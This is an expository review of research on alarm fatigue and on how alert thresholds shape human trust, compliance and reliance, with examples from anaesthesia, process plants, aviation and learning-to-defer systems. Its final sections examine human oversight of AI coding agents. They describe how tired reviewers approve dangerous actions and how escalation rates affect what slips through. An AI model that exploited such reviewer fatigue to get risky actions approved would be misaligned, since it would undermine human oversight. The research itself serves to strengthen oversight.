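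Watson and colleagues observed a small alarm flood during one operation. The patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and breathing began to fall quickly, and alarms came from three monitoring systems. Before the alarms started, the anaesthetist had noticed the trend and had a finger ready to silence them. He then concentrated on the patient. Readings on other devices also reached their alarm limits, but with the sound off these alarms only flashed, and he missed them.

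The anaesthetist knew that the patient was in trouble and silenced the alarms because he had no use for them at that moment, not because he distrusted them. The alarms were most numerous when he had the least attention to spare. A higher PPV would not have helped, because they were true.

### Ways to reduce the load

Process engineers remove alarms that need no response through what they call alarm rationalisation. They review each alarm and ask what the operator should do about it. If the answer is nothing, the signal should be a log entry or a display message instead. Drew and colleagues suggest the same for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can last for years, with the monitor sounding an alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops. At Adelaide, suppressing repeated alarms would have removed 64.6% of the sounds, although Watson and colleagues warn that a preoccupied anaesthetist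 might then forget the original alarm.

Small changes to an alarm limit can greatly change the number of alarms, because many readings lie just beyond the limit. *An Evidence Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance* (2011) reports that the Johns Hopkins Hospital cut oxygen alarms in one unit by 63% when it lowered the limit from 90% to 88% saturation. With the lower limit, a patient who really is deteriorating will also set off the alarm slightly later, or not at all if saturation stops at 89%.

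An alarm with a delay sounds only after the reading has been beyond its limit for a set time. In the same report, a 15-second delay cut low-oxygen alarms in a recovery unit by 60%. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have prevented nearly all of those, but it would also have made the other 73,000 or so sound half a minute late.

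A deadband, which is a gap between the values at which an alarm starts and stops, prevents the alarm from repeatedly going on and off (chattering). For example, if a tank alarm sounds when the level rises above 60% and stops when it falls below 60%, a surface rippling between 59.5% and 60.5% sets off a new alarm with each ripple. If the alarm stops only when the level falls below 58%, the same ripples set off only one alarm. A deadband doesn't delay the first alarm, but the alarm may stay on after the level has returned to normal.

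Unlike a higher limit, a delay gives the machine more evidence, because real faults tend to last longer than stray readings. It can therefore raise the alarm's sensitivity (d′), but the alarm sounds later. Delays suit a slowly filling tank much better than a car that has lost the lane markings on a bend.

When one disturbance causes 50 alarms, a system with information about how they are related can group them into one. Herdt and colleagues describe research on a three-day alarm flood, in which engineers measured how far past changes in one signal helped to predict changes in another. Two main alarms would have been enough. Another project used fault trees, diagrams showing which failures cause others, and cut alarms on helicopter flights by 80%. But the analysis of the three-day flood relied on data recorded during the flood, and an operator facing a disturbance that nobody has analysed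 still sees every alarm.

Some alarms are useful only in certain phases of operation, so they could be suppressed in the others. A low-flow alarm, for example, is pointless when operators have shut a plant down on purpose. Most of the static alarms in the heart operations Schmid studied came while a machine was doing the work of the patient's heart and lungs, when ordinary limits are a poor guide to the patient's condition. At Adelaide, about a quarter of all alarms, excluding repeats, came as patients woke up, and only one of these got a response. Watson and colleagues nevertheless list missed events as the danger of suppressing alarms by phase. If the system misidentifies the phase, it will silence an alarm that someone needs.

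All these methods use information about the process or the patient, but not about what the supervisor already knows. Herdt and colleagues tried to include this by tracking the eyes of 24 engineering students while they monitored a simulated plant for alarms and kept a tank level within limits. If a student had looked at a reading at least twice shortly before its alarm, and the reading was close to its limit, fluctuating strongly or heading for the limit, the alarm appeared as a silent outline. Students preferred this to standard alarms, but none of the three versions significantly improved their control of the tank. Looking at a reading also doesn't guarantee understanding it, so such a system could mute the alarm for someone who is looking at the problem but hasn't recognised it.

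### Alarms that people switch off

People who can't reduce the number of alarms in these ways often silence or disable them. In 10 of the 42 operations at Adelaide, the anaesthetists silenced the main monitor's alarms for long stretches. Drew and colleagues describe staff who silence alarms at a central station without checking the patient, or disable them permanently. They also cite US Food and Drug Administration warnings about deaths after such silencing.

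Disabling an alarm is worse than answering it late because its hit rate falls to zero. Studies of response time miss this because a disabled alarm produces no response to time. A ward where staff have switched off the most irritating alarms could even appear to have improved, with fewer alarms and faster responses to the rest. Watson's figures on silencing are therefore useful, although they cover only two weeks at one hospital.

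The anaesthetist who complained about noise from the surgeon's tool kept the alarm on, because switching it off might mean missing an important one. Staff on a busy unit face this choice many times a day, and an alarm switched off for a good reason can easily stay off after the reason has gone. Operators also adjust alarms to get earlier warnings. Herdt and colleagues cite a field study in a nuclear power plant, where operators tightened alarm limits or set up extra early alarms for readings they suspected of drifting. But Herdt and colleagues also note that letting operators change limits sometimes increases missed events and gives operators the extra work of resetting alarms.

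Watson and colleagues proposed replacing some alarms with a continuous sound. A pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger, already beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch falls as the oxygen level falls. Anaesthetists often look up when the pitch changes, before any alarm. The team calculated that replacing the limit alarms for oxygen and breathing with similar sounds would have cut the number of alarm sounds in the 42 operations by about half. It would also have removed ten useful alarms, seven of which the anaesthetist had acted on, though the continuous sound would still have carried the information. The team thought this might be safer than silencing the monitors, as happened in ten operations. But they would not recommend removing the alarms before testing the idea in a simulator, because anaesthetists who could hear a patient's breathing might well watch the screen differently.

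## How false alarms and missed failures affect trust in alerts and in silence

An alarm is silent most of the time, and supervisors have to decide how far to trust its silence as well as its alerts. If false alarms make them doubt only the alerts, supervisors can still leave the machine alone the rest of the time. But if supervisors come to doubt the silence too, they have to keep watching the machine, which is the work the alarm was supposed to save them.

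### Two responses to one alarm

Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), the experiment in which students kept responding to worthless warnings, suggested that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions. Meyer developed the idea in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is taking the action an alert calls for, and reliance is refraining from action while the alarm is silent. For example, a cockpit light might warn of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies with the light by turning on the carburettor heat when it comes on, and relies on it by leaving the heat off while it is dark.

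Responses to alerts and to silence should depend on different numbers. An alert is worth acting on when its positive predictive value (PPV) is above a critical level that depends on how bad each kind of error is. During silence, the chance of a failure is one minus the negative predictive value (NPV), so it is worth acting only when 1 − NPV is above that same level.

False alarms lower the PPV but barely change the NPV. In the earlier example, an alert catches 95% of failures and 1 case in 1,000 fails. If its false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 20%, the PPV falls from 4.5% to 0.5%, but the NPV falls only from 99.995% to 99.994%. A supervisor who knew these figures would have good reason to doubt the alerts but none to doubt the silence.

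Researchers hypothesised from this that false alarms would lower compliance, misses would lower reliance, and neither error would affect the other response. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) set out to test this independence in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They say Meyer's paper implies it without quite stating it.

### Support from simulated flight

Compliance is fairly easy to measure by how often or how quickly people respond to alerts. Reliance is harder to measure because a person who trusts the silence does nothing. Researchers usually infer it from performance on a second task, since people who keep checking the gauges while the alarm is silent have less attention left for other work.

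In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens had participants fly a simulated drone between waypoints and look for targets while monitoring four system gauges with an auditory alert. More misses affected only measures of reliance (trusting the system when it is silent), as the hypothesis predicts, but more false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance (responding to alerts). The experiments could not settle the matter because their measures of the second task were not very sensitive and participants encountered only a few errors of each kind.

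An eye-tracking study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), also found evidence against the hypothesis that false alarms affect only compliance. Participants whose alert gave many false alarms looked more at the gauges and less at their other tasks. Under the hypothesis, this should have happened only with an alert that missed failures.

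*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) offers better support for one half of the hypothesis. Twelve student pilots steered a cursor with a joystick, as a stand-in for flying, while an imperfect alert helped them spot aircraft on a collision course. Another 12 did the same with a lower alert threshold. The first on-off alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. The second missed only 4 but gave 16 false alarms.

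Average steering error fell by about 11%, from 274 to 245. Pilots who had fewer misses to worry about could apparently go longer without checking the traffic display. They also distinguished conflicts from harmless traffic much better, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain an improvement this large.

The evidence on compliance is much less clear. According to the paper's summary, compliance decreased as the alert became more prone to false alarms, but overall response times did not differ significantly. Pilots were about a second slower only in some conditions, such as when steering was easy. For the on-off alert, a direct comparison of responses to true alerts and to missed conflicts even suggested higher compliance and higher reliance at the lower threshold. The alerts' PPV may have stayed too high for a cry-wolf effect, falling only from 78%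 to 72%. Wickens and Colcombe advise against extending the result to systems whose PPV is well below 50%. The two groups of pilots also took part in separate experiments, so other differences between them could have affected the results.

### False alarms alone and misses alone

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley published a stronger test in a 2007 journal article. They had 32 students keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and participants had to work out from two numbers whether its value was still safe. There were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and the value left the safe range in half of them.

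One group had no aid, and a second had an alert that was always right. The third group's alert caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 trouble-free trials. The fourth group's alert never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect alert | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
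| PPV | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Tracking error before any alert or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |
| Sensitivity of participants' decisions (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Responded to true alerts | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Accepted a correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |

(The report's text gives the tracking errors of the first two groups the other way round, but it also says that the perfect alert seemed to help, so the labels are probably swapped.)

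The main evidence that compliance and reliance are not independent is the tracking error of 243, which the researchers measured early in each trial, before any alert or failure. The false-alarm-prone alert never missed a failure, so participants using it had no reason to look at the gauge while it was silent. They still tracked significantly worse than participants with the perfect alert, and Dixon and colleagues concluded that the false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance.

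Participants may instead have tracked poorly because they were preparing to check an alert they expected but could not trust, even if they trusted the silence completely. The alert sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and was wrong nearly half the time. To check it, participants had to work out the safe range first, and a sensible person might do that before the alert came, neglecting the joystick during the silence. Participants accepted 92% of correct silences, against 93% with the perfect alert, which fits this explanation, although each participant had only eight such trials.

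Participants accepted only 35% of the false alarms but responded to 93% of the true ones. Rejecting a false alarm is the right decision, so this pattern of compliance looks more like cross-checking than learned distrust. The harm was mostly to the other task and to the accuracy of participants' decisions. False alarms reduced accuracy more than misses did, but the difference in tracking error between the false-alarm and miss groups was not statistically significant.

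### One level of trust or two

On a rival account, people have a single level of trust in a device. Any mistake lowers it, so they then believe both its alerts and its silence less. This would explain why false alarms seem to reduce reliance. It also predicts that misses reduce compliance, but participants in the misses-only group responded to every true alert.

State-trace analysis, the method of Rice's *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009), gives a general way to compare the accounts. The researcher plots compliance against reliance for each condition. If a single level of trust drives both, all points must lie on one rising curve, because a condition that raises one response can't lower the other. The groups in the table seem to break this rule. Those with false alarms responded to about 67% of all their alerts and accepted 92% of correct silences,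 while those with misses responded to 100% and accepted 82%. (The eight silent trials per person make the comparison a rough one.)

Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, had participants look for an enemy target in a series of images after an aid gave its recommendation. They varied the aid's reliability and the type of error, compared four models, and concluded that only one with several processes of trust could explain the results. This counts against a single level of trust, but it doesn't show that the processes are independent of each other.

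Alerts in these experiments often made only one type of error, which is unusual outside the laboratory. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler used cues that made both. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". Two groups had cues with a PPV of 0.9 and an NPV of either 0.75 or 0.95. The other two had cues with an NPV of 0.9 and a PPV of either 0.75 or 0.95.

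The researchers measured compliance as how much more readily people reported a target after a red cue than with no cue, and reliance as how much less readily they did so after a green one. The NPV did not significantly affect compliance, but the PPV clearly affected reliance. When the PPV was 0.75, participants ignored the green cue, although it was right nine times out of ten.

Misses seem to leave compliance intact, but both types of error reduce reliance. One explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily because misses are silent. Wiczorek and colleagues doubted this explanation because their experiment showed a cue in every trial and gave feedback on every decision. They suggest that people may fear misses more, and so stop relying on a device's silence as soon as they lose any trust in the device. In the quality-control experiment described earlier, Wiczorek and Meyer found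 that trust after training predicted later reliance (a correlation of 0.31) but not compliance, which fits that suggestion.

Distrust may also spread between devices. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice gave 36 participants two gauges, each with its own aid. The aids differed in reliability, but the data suggested that participants did not judge them separately.

### When silence means the machine is sure

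A low-confidence alert appears when the machine's confidence estimate for its output falls below a cutoff, and stays silent otherwise. Because the alerts and the silence depend on the same estimate, a supervisor who finds that most alerts are false has to decide what that implies about the output that raised no alert.

False alerts may come from a cautious threshold, which makes silence especially trustworthy, or from a poor estimate, which doesn't. Suppose two machines each flag 30% of their trouble-free cases. The first has a d′ of 2.6 and catches 98% of failures, while the second has a d′ of 1.05 and catches 70%. If failures are rare, nearly all the alerts from both machines are false and the supervisor can hardly tell the machines apart, yet the second misses about 15 times as many failures. A supervisor who trusts silence less after many false alerts may therefore be reasoning sensibly.

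A supervisor who distrusts only the alerts dismisses them and otherwise leaves the machine alone, so nobody checks its output. If the distrust spreads beyond the alerts, the supervisor checks the output whether or not there is an alert, which is safer but gives up much of the benefit of delegating the work.

Low trust in a detector may hurt performance on other tasks. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024), 130 participants did a tracking task while a detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" for each new set of drone photos. The detector was wrong 30% to 38% of the time, and participants could view only the tracking task or the photos at any moment. The 25 participants whose trust stayed very low looked at the photos in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the largest group. They scored 562 out of 1,000 for tracking, compared with 695,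 and did not detect threats significantly better.

These people distrusted the detector for their own reasons, since the researchers did not assign anyone to distrust it. Chung and Yang also did not report checks after "Danger" and after "Clear" separately, so the figures don't show how much of the extra checking came from doubting the silence. Still, constant checking is expensive, and people may not keep it up. In the chemical plant experiments, participants with a third task gave up many of their cross-checks. A supervisor who begins by checking everything could end up checking nothing when the workload rises, with the alerts already discredited. (No experiment described here followed people long enough to see this.)

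### Telling users about false alarms

If people can't tell a cautious threshold from a poor detector, a designer could tell them how the threshold is set. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, with 70 adults who searched sonar images for naval mines. A program drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. Its sensitivity (d′) was 2.0 throughout, but its threshold changed between two blocks of 100 images. At one setting it flagged 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines, and at the other it flagged 24% and missed 10%.

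Half of the participants learned the false-alarm rate before each block, and also that a higher rate meant the program might find more mines. They reported more trust in the program than the others did. But the false-alarm rate made no significant difference to trust in either group, so there was no significant loss of trust for the disclosure to reverse. The paper's results don't support its conclusion that false alarms reduced trust among uninformed participants.

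When the program reported mines more readily, uninformed participants did too, although mines were just as common as before, while informed participants hardly changed. Disclosure did not significantly improve detection. Participants were right about 81% of the time at the lower false-alarm rate and 82% at the higher, no better than the 84% they had reached without the program after some practice.

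The script's wording may have limited the benefit. It gave the program's false-alarm rate as 24% or 12% of the trials, but these were percentages of the trials without a mine. Since half of the images contained a mine, false alarms occurred in only 12% or 6% of all trials. Knocton and colleagues recommend that future research look at giving people the PPV, which was 79% at the higher false-alarm rate and 87% at the lower. For images without a rectangle, participants would have needed the NPV, which was 88% at the higher false-alarm rate and 80% at the lower.

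## Where to set the alert threshold

In the sonar experiment, telling people an alarm's false-alarm rate did not help them find more mines, so the designer's choice of threshold matters a great deal. The textbook way to set it is to weigh the burden of a needless alert against the loss that a response would prevent. This assumes that the supervisor responds to every alert, but many people in the experiments and workplaces described so far did not.

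### The cost rule

The rule makes the same comparison as a supervisor deciding whether an alarm is worth answering, but it looks at each case separately instead of at the average of all alerts. Let C be the cost of a needless alert, such as the supervisor's lost time, and L the loss that a response would avert if the failure is real. If the machine estimates that it will fail in the current case with probability p, it should give an alert when

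p > C / (C + L)

If a needless alert wastes one minute and a response to a real failure saves 99 minutes, the cutoff is a 1% probability of failure. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that correspond to real failures, is higher than 1% because the alerts also include cases in which failure is much more likely.

Many alarms produce only a score, not a probability. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the version of the rule that signal detection theory uses for scores. It depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a score is among failures than among trouble-free cases. With b as the base rate, the machine should give an alert when the likelihood ratio is above

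(1 − b) / b × C / L

At a base rate of 2%, the first part of this formula is 49. If missing a failure is as bad as giving a needless alert, a score has to be 49 times as common among failures as in normal operation to justify an alert. If missing a failure is 49 times as bad, the score only has to be more common among failures, which puts the threshold where the two bell curves cross. If failures become ten times rarer and ten times more harmful to miss, the threshold stays almost the same.

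L is the loss that a response averts, not the whole loss from a failure, so it is easy to overestimate. A takeover request half a second before the car leaves the road averts very little. The same is true if the supervisor often ignores alerts or responds wrongly. If a response averts the loss only with probability r, the designer should replace L with r × L. In the example with 99 minutes, the cutoff rises from 1% to about 2% when r is 0.5, and to about 5% when r is 0.2. An alarm that people answer badly should therefore sound less often, even before counting any harm that extra alerts do to later responses.

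### The best threshold for the alarm and the supervisor together

Because of that harm, the best threshold for an alarm on its own may be a poor one for the person who uses it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed this mathematically. In their model, an automated monitor alerts a person, who may look at the data and confirm or reject the alert. Both work from noisy information, and their noise is partly correlated. A misleading sensor reading that sets off the alarm can therefore mislead the person too, so the person's check corrects fewer errors than an independent check would.

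Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the best combination of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold does not give the best results for the alarm and operator together. The joint performance of alarm and operator depended strongly on how the threshold fitted the operator's way of monitoring, and designers could improve it greatly by considering the operator's workload when setting the threshold.

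Suppose a machine handles 1,000 cases and fails in 20 of them, and its alert has a d′ of about 2.2. The designer can set a lenient threshold, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, or a strict one, with a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 2%.

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 1,000 cases | 313 | about 31 |
| True alerts | 19 | 11 |
| PPV | 6% | 36% |
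| Failures caught if the supervisor checks every alert | 19 | 11 |
| Failures caught if the supervisor responds in proportion to the PPV | about 1 | about 4 |
| Failures caught if the supervisor has time for 31 checks | about 2 | 11 |

For a supervisor who checks everything, the lenient threshold catches eight more failures and adds about 274 false alarms. It is the better choice if missing one failure is worse than about 34 false alarms.

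For a supervisor who matches responses to the PPV, the strict threshold is better however bad a missed failure is. With the lenient threshold, the supervisor responds to 6% of the alerts, or one true alert and about 18 false ones. With the strict threshold, the supervisor responds to 36%, or four true alerts and about seven false ones. The cost rule can therefore lead to the wrong choice of threshold. If a missed failure is 100 times as bad as a needless alert, the rule clearly favours the lenient threshold, but a supervisor who matches will miss about 19 of the 20 failures with it and 16 with the strict one.

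Exact matching probably exaggerates the difference between the thresholds. In the chemical plant experiment without cross-checks, participants who mixed their responses answered about 20% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and 47% at 0.3. Supervisors who responded at those rates would catch at most about four failures with the lenient threshold and at least five with the strict one. Many other participants ignored nearly all the alarms at a PPV of 0.1, and a supervisor who did that would catch none with the lenient threshold.

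The last row of the table describes supervisors who are willing to check alerts but have limited time. If they pick alerts at random, they need to check about 181 of the 313 lenient alerts to catch as many failures as they would by checking all 31 strict ones. A supervisor with time for 100 checks would catch about six failures with the lenient threshold, 11 with the strict one, and 16 with an intermediate threshold that gives about 100 alerts. In general, when time is short, the best threshold is the one that gives about as many alerts as the supervisor can check.

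The choice of threshold therefore depends heavily on how long each check takes. At eight seconds each, as in the chemical plant experiments, checking 313 alerts takes about 42 minutes and checking 31 takes four. If each check means reading a script for two minutes, 313 alerts take more than ten hours and 31 take about one. The lenient threshold suits supervisors who have quick, reliable checks and little else to do.

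The strict threshold gives no alert for nine failures, compared with one for the lenient threshold, and PPV does not count these misses. A supervisor who looks only after an alert will miss all nine. How much this matters depends on what the supervisor does when there is no alert. The en route air traffic controllers described earlier often changed an aircraft's path before any alert, so a stricter threshold might make little difference to them, but a driver who is reading while the car steers itself depends on the alert.

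Experiments with cockpit traffic displays have given conflicting results about low thresholds. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that four false alarms for every miss could be justified. But in the four experiments in Colcombe's dissertation, which used an alarm built into a traffic display, higher false-alarm rates led to more tracking error and poorer working memory. The benefit of a low threshold may therefore depend on the task.

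Supervisors can also respond to a low threshold by turning the alarm off. Sorkin thought people do this because the thresholds produce so many false alarms, according to *Robert Daniel Sorkin* (2019), his obituary in Acoustics Today. This idea led him to the likelihood alarm, which has more than two states.

### Thresholds that users set themselves

If the best threshold depends on the supervisor, supervisors could choose it themselves. Botzer and colleagues tested how well people do this. In their first experiment, 72 industrial engineering students decided whether to produce or discard each of a series of products. Their only information was a signal that showed red for a suspected fault and green otherwise. The students set the signal's threshold on a sliding scale and could change it after every ten products.

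Before each batch of 40 products, the students learned how common faults were (15% or 85%) and how many points they would lose for each type of error. In some batches they lost 120 points for a missed fault and 50 for a false alarm, and in others it was the reverse. One group got only this information. Another also saw the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each threshold they considered, and a third saw the PPV and the negative predictive value (NPV).

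Students who saw the predictive values lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 9.9 for those who saw the hit and false-alarm rates and 11.8 for those who saw neither. Only the difference between 8.7 and 11.8 was statistically significant. In a second experiment with 57 students, the corresponding losses were 7.5, 9.5 and 12.8, and students who saw either kind of information lost significantly less than those who saw neither.

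Even the students who saw the predictive values adjusted too little for the penalties. By the formula above, swapping the two penalties should have changed the likelihood ratio at the threshold almost sixfold, but on average the students changed it by a factor of about 1.6. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", after the Greek letter that stands for the likelihood ratio. Experience with the task did not correct it.

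This may be because many students, by their own account, looked for a setting that gave them about 95% certainty about one kind of event and about 85% about the other. In the group that saw the predictive values, this strategy kept the NPV near 95% when faults were rare and the PPV near 95% when they were common. The costs had almost no influence on the threshold in either case.

This rule of thumb worked fairly well in the experiment, where at least 15% of the products were faulty, but it would be dangerous when failures are rare. In the example with 20 failures in 1,000 cases, the NPV is 98% even if the alarm never sounds, so a target of 95% does not constrain the threshold. A supervisor who also wanted a PPV of 85% would have to choose a threshold so strict that the alarm caught fewer than three of the 20 failures, even though both percentages would look reassuring.

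Botzer and colleagues excluded three of the 72 students from the analysis because their settings were far from everyone else's. These students had pushed the threshold to one end of the scale and left it there for a whole batch. The researchers took this as a lack of involvement in the task, which is reasonable in an experiment. In a workplace, such a setting would make the alarm sound nearly all the time or hardly ever, and someone would still have to rely on it.

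Some evidence is more favourable to letting users set the threshold. Botzer and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, in which participants who adjusted their own thresholds moved them in the wrong direction about 30% of the time but still did nearly as well as those given an automatically optimised one. In Botzer's own experiments, students followed the signals they had set in more than 90% of decisions, which was the right strategy because they had no other information. Choosing a threshold might make people more willing to trust the alarm, but these experiments can't show this because they had no group with a fixed threshold.

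Unlike most supervisors, these students knew the fault rate and the exact costs, and they learned after every product whether their decision had been right. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, analysed when users can set a threshold well. They found that the correct setting is hard to work out, especially because users react strongly to false alarms, and that the necessary information is hard to collect. They concluded that users are unlikely to choose adequate settings.

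Users learn slowly how many failures an alert misses, and this is easy to underestimate. Suppose a machine fails once a month, and its user wants to know whether the alert catches 95% of failures or only 55%. After five months, an alert that catches 95% has about a 77% chance of having caught all five failures, and one that catches 55% has about a 5% chance. So the user needs about five months to get a fairly good idea, and that assumes every missed failure comes to light. Meanwhile, false alarms appear every day, so someone who adjusts the threshold from experience will mostly see reasons to make the alert go off less often.

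A designer could still use supervisors' knowledge of how much time they have and how much a needless alert disrupts them, though the designer usually knows better how the alert performs. For example, the supervisor could choose a number of alerts per shift, and the system could calculate the threshold and show how many failures it would probably miss. None of the studies above tested such a control, but the results of Botzer and colleagues suggest that the display should include the consequences of a miss as well as the percentages.

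### Passing cases to people who tire

A supervisor's capacity also changes during the day, so a threshold that works in the morning can be wrong by noon. Machine-learning researchers have studied when a classifier should answer a case itself and when it should pass the case to a human expert. In their method, called learning to defer, the system learns from data which cases to pass on, usually by comparing the expert's chance of being right with the classifier's confidence in its own answer. Most such systems have treated the expert's chance of being right as constant over time.

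Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, modelled an expert whose accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls with fatigue, instead of staying constant. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases it has already passed to the expert. In the simulations with images of colon tissue, the expert's accuracy starts at 80% to 90% and peaks at 90% to 100% within the first ten cases. It then falls along an S-shaped curve towards 60% to 70%, most steeply after 25 to 50 cases. Cases that the classifier handles do not tire the simulated expert.

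FALCON uses both the image and the number of cases the expert has already handled to decide whether the expert or the classifier answers. It can send a hard image to the expert early in the session and classify an equally hard one itself later, when the classifier is more likely to be right than the tired expert. The designer limits the share of cases that go to the expert, and the system learns the most accurate policy within those limits.

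On four sets of images, FALCON was about one to three percentage points more accurate than the best competing method, averaged over all ways of dividing the work between classifier and expert. The advantage depended on how fast the expert tired. When Zhang and colleagues trained the systems on each pattern of fatigue separately, the gain on one image set was less than one point for an expert who stayed accurate and five points for one whose accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases.

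The experts were all simulated. To compare their curves with human behaviour, Zhang and colleagues used a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. They applied this decline to the colon images, and FALCON again did better than the other methods. This is a useful check on the size of the decline, but the radiologists read different images, were not given cases selected for difficulty, and showed no warm-up phase. Zhang and colleagues list as limitations the lack of real human studies and the assumption that every case is equally tiring.

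Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe a system that does not assume a fixed fatigue curve. One version learns how the expert's accuracy changes with position in the session, and another also tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right. If the classifier is 80% confident, either version should pass the case to an expert who is currently right 90% of the time but keep it if the expert's accuracy has fallen to 75%.

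They give two pieces of evidence that such changes are real. In a mammography study they cite, with 197 radiologists, specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. In a public set of image labels, they found nine annotators who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than ten points from the first half of a session to the second. Because these nine were selected for their decline, they don't show how common such declines are.

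The researchers then used the accuracy curves of three real annotators to simulate experts, and also replayed the 200 answers that each annotator had given. In the replay, the system that tracked recent answers improved accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over a fixed rule for passing on cases. These gains were close to the simulated ones, although the smallest could be due to chance. The replay is better evidence than a purely simulated expert, but the annotators had labelled the images without any such system, so it can't show how they would have responded to a stream of selected cases.

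Information about recent errors added little, at most 0.4 points, as long as the expert behaved as in training. Knowing when in the session people usually get worse was nearly enough. A test with chest X-rays also produced clear gains, but Mou and colleagues had amplified the expert's decline in that test to make the methods easier to tell apart.

A system that adapts to fatigue can fail in ways a fixed threshold can't. Mou and colleagues point out that if the system rarely passes cases to the expert, it can't detect that the expert has recovered. If it takes over more cases because the expert seems tired, there is less human oversight just when the classifier may be making mistakes. The expert would also find silence harder to interpret late in a shift, since it could mean either that the classifier is confident or that the system is withholding cases because it rates the expert as too tired.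 Neither system can postpone a hard case until the next morning, which for many decisions would be better than a guess by an unsure machine or an exhausted person.

### A simulated reviewer for AI agents

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied similar ideas to an AI coding agent whose riskier actions need a person's approval. The test set contained 125 actions, many chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Simple rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest. The system allowed actions below a threshold and escalated the others to a reviewer.

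Following the usual reasoning that misses are far worse than false alarms, the penalties were 1 for escalating a safe action, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 50 for allowing one that should have been blocked. If an action is either safe or one that should be blocked, minimizing the expected penalty means escalating it when the chance that it should be blocked is above 2%. With a perfect reviewer, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty.

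Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. This reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that minimum at the 65th review.

| Reviews before the reviewer starts to tire | Escalation rate with the lowest risk | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the system escalates everything |
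|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The risk was lowest when the system escalated 64% to 72% of actions. When it escalated fewer, it allowed too many dangerous actions itself, and when it escalated more, the tired reviewer approved too many. These figures extend Sorkin and Woods's point about alarms to a new kind of supervisor.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve behind these figures, however, and states that the existence of an optimum below full escalation follows directly from that assumption. No human reviewers took part in the study. To test how far reviewers agree on what is risky, Turan had a language model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer. Their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the pragmatic persona labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe while the cautious one labelled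 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these personas did.

The optimal percentages also depend heavily on the test set. By Turan's own labels, 83 of the 125 actions (66%) needed approval or blocking, so even a perfect system would have escalated that many. In ordinary use, where most agent actions are routine, the best escalation rate would probably be far lower. The simulation is evidence that escalating everything can be worse than escalating less, if people tire roughly as assumed, but 64% to 72% is not a target for real systems.

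Real reviewers may differ from the simulated one mainly at the start of a session. Even then, the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command less than 20% of the time, the rate Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer, though these testers had nothing at stake. If many people miss the danger when they are fresh, a stricter threshold will help less than it does in the simulation, because it reduces the number of prompts without making the remaining ones easier to understand.

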